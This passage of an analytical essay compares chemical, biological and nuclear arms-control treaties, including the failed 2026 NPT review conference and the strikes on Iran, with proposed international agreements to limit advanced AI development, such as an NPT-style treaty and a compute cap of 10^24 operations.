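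The holders then took a long time to carry it out. Eight countries declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, more than 90 per cent of it Russian or American. Both countries missed the final deadline of April 2012, with Russia finishing in 2017 and the United States in 2023. Iran and others complained about the delay, but no member left the convention over it. Inspectors verified the destruction as it went on, so a late holder could prove that it was still keeping its promise. Article VI of the NPT sets no comparable measure of progress, so slow progress is harder to tell from none.

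President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, before any treaty required it, partly because his advisers feared that poorer countries would learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972, so American restraint may well have helped to produce it. But the convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its own secret programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme who later moved to the United States, recalled that he and his colleagues did not believe the Americans had stopped.

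Nixon's advisers had recognized that a holder that stops research has less to leak. An American agency had paid for Zippe's centrifuge reports, and other countries had already learned from them how to enrich uranium. This kind of restraint makes acquisition slower and costlier for an entrant, even one that thinks the holder is a hypocrite.

The comparison with nuclear weapons has limits. Gas is of limited use in battle, biological weapons are hard to aim and may infect the attacker's own side, and neither deters an invasion as well as a nuclear weapon does. This low military value may explain why the treaties are fair and why states comply with them. Verification is also harder for biological weapons, because a small weapons laboratory can look just like a vaccine laboratory, whereas inspectors can count warheads and account for uranium.

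Governments do not always judge each treaty separately. Egypt has long refused to join the Chemical Weapons Convention until Israel joins the NPT. This link is unusually explicit, although Egypt may also find it useful to keep the option of having chemical weapons.

### The nuclear rules in 2026

The holders showed less restraint than usual in early 2026. New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired in February, and no treaty now caps the two largest arsenals. Russia had already suspended its participation in 2023, so inspections had stopped before the limits lapsed. On 28 February, the United States and Israel, both nuclear-armed, began attacking Iran, which has no nuclear weapons and is a member of the NPT.

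The NPT's members met in New York two months later for their review conference. After four weeks, diplomats from 130 states left without an agreed document, as they had in 2015 and 2022. If the linkage claim is right, we would expect roughly this result after such a start to the year. But the dispute that did most to prevent agreement was about something else.

The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the conference's eight-page final draft included the sentence "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons." Diplomats said that the United States insisted on criticism of Iran, which Iran refused to accept. Iran also objected to the removal of an earlier draft's condemnation of the attacks on its safeguarded nuclear sites. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided on 22 May not to put the text to the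 members. He called the paragraph on Iran a very important reason for the impasse and said that other sections had caused difficulties too.

The failure is therefore weak evidence about disarmament promises. It would be weak even without the dispute over Iran, because the conference works by consensus. If each of 130 delegations independently had a 99.5 per cent chance of accepting a text, they would all accept it 52 per cent of the time. If each delegation's chance fell to 99 per cent, the chance of agreement would fall to 27 per cent. Real delegations influence each other, but the example shows why we can infer little about most members' views from a failed conference.

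The two previous failures also arose from specific disputes. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. That dispute had more to do with the original bargain, since the holders had promised in 1995 to work towards such a zone. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. In all three cases the dispute involved one or more holders but had little to do with how many warheads they owned.

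Do warned that a third failure was disastrous for the nonproliferation regime. The failure does leave members without an agreed plan, and Khotcholava (2026) sees lasting divisions over disarmament, nonproliferation and peaceful uses in *The fault lines that persist six months on*. But the 2015 failure did not stop members from enforcing the treaty, and in 2026 they still expressed general support for it. Less cooperation with inspectors, or governments openly ignoring sanctions, would be a more worrying sign than another failure to agree on a document.

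The attacks on Iran may matter more to an entrant than anything said in New York. They raise the penalty, S, because a government can now expect bombing if others think it is getting close to a weapon. But they may also raise the value of a weapon, V, because a leader can conclude that the United States attacks countries without the bomb and leaves North Korea alone. Under the strict controls of the earlier example, where the threshold is about 253, an entrant that values a weapon at 200 stops. If the attacks raise that value to 300 and leave the penalty at 30, it goes ahead. If they also double the penalty to 60, the threshold rises to about 339 and the entrant stops.

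After the strikes of June 2025, Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, and some legislators called for withdrawal from the NPT. Iran still took part in the treaty's 2026 conference as a member. By staying in, Iran can still argue that its attackers broke the rules, and it avoids signalling that it will build a bomb.

The United States has loosened its restrictions on South Korea for a different reason. In November 2025 it said it would support a process leading to civilian enrichment and reprocessing there, although in 1976 it had pressed the country to give up reprocessing. Both would make hedging easier. South Korean interest in a bomb has grown mostly because of North Korea's arsenal and renewed doubts about American protection.

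### What AI developers would have to give up

Holders of advanced AI face the same choice the nuclear powers faced in 1968. They can ask others to stay behind while they keep what they have, or they can accept limits themselves. Published proposals for AI treaties differ on which they should do.

A treaty modeled on the NPT would let the leading countries keep their most capable AI systems. Other countries would agree not to build such systems and to accept inspections, in return for access to AI services and a promise of restraint by the leaders. The leaders would have to concede little, so the United States and China might accept such a treaty more readily. It would also draw the same complaint that non-nuclear states have made about the NPT for half a century. Countries might object more strongly in the case of AI, since one that gives up advanced AI may lose a large industry as well as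 a weapon.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival, proposed a stricter arrangement in November 2025 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than people at almost every mental task. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans large training runs and some kinds of AI research. Governments would track AI chips and check how their owners used them.

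| | Treaty on the NPT's model | The institute's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Leading developers | Keep their best systems and promise restraint | Stop training above 10^24 operations |
| Other countries | Forgo the best systems and accept inspections | Accept the same limit and the same checks |
| Main objection | Two classes of member | Very high cost to the leaders |

The limit of 10^24 operations is a tenth of the European Union's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's. On the earlier assumptions about chip prices, a training run of that size costs about $1.4 million, which many universities and small companies could afford. Inspectors would therefore have to watch far more than a few giant data centres. An agreement this strict would need a lot of help from governments with no leading AI company, which are the governments the linkage claim is about.

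Equal limits would still leave members unequal. A country whose companies had already trained a model with 10^26 operations could presumably keep using it, while a newcomer could train models with only a hundredth as many operations. Newcomers might see this as another privilege for countries that started early, like the Nuclear Suppliers Group's exception for those that already had enrichment technology. Open-weight models would reduce the inequality, because a newcomer could run a model it was no longer allowed to train.

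A leader that stopped alone would probably lose its position quickly. In the earlier example, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute was about 11 months behind, so it would catch up in about 11 months if the leader stopped. It might take a little longer if it had relied on the leader's published methods or on distillation. For example, if the yearly gain from better methods fell from threefold to twofold, catching up would take about 13 months. One AI developer's restraint would slow others by giving them less to copy, but only an agreement that included its main competitors could hold them back for long.

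Holders' promises so far are much more modest than either proposal. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and China's Zhipu AI, voluntarily agreed to publish safety frameworks. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a set level. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The European and Californian laws are binding, but they set no upper limit on what a developer may build.

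The United States has asked much of other countries through its chip controls, and its June 2026 order cut off allies whose help it would need to enforce any treaty. It is too early to know whether those allies would enforce AI rules more willingly if American companies accepted a limit, because no country has yet offered them that bargain. The chemical convention suggests that any such limit should be designed so that compliance is easy to check. Inspectors could weigh the remaining American and Russian chemical stockpiles, but under the Seoul commitments each company sets its own risk thresholds, so outsiders may not be able to tell when a company has broken its promise.
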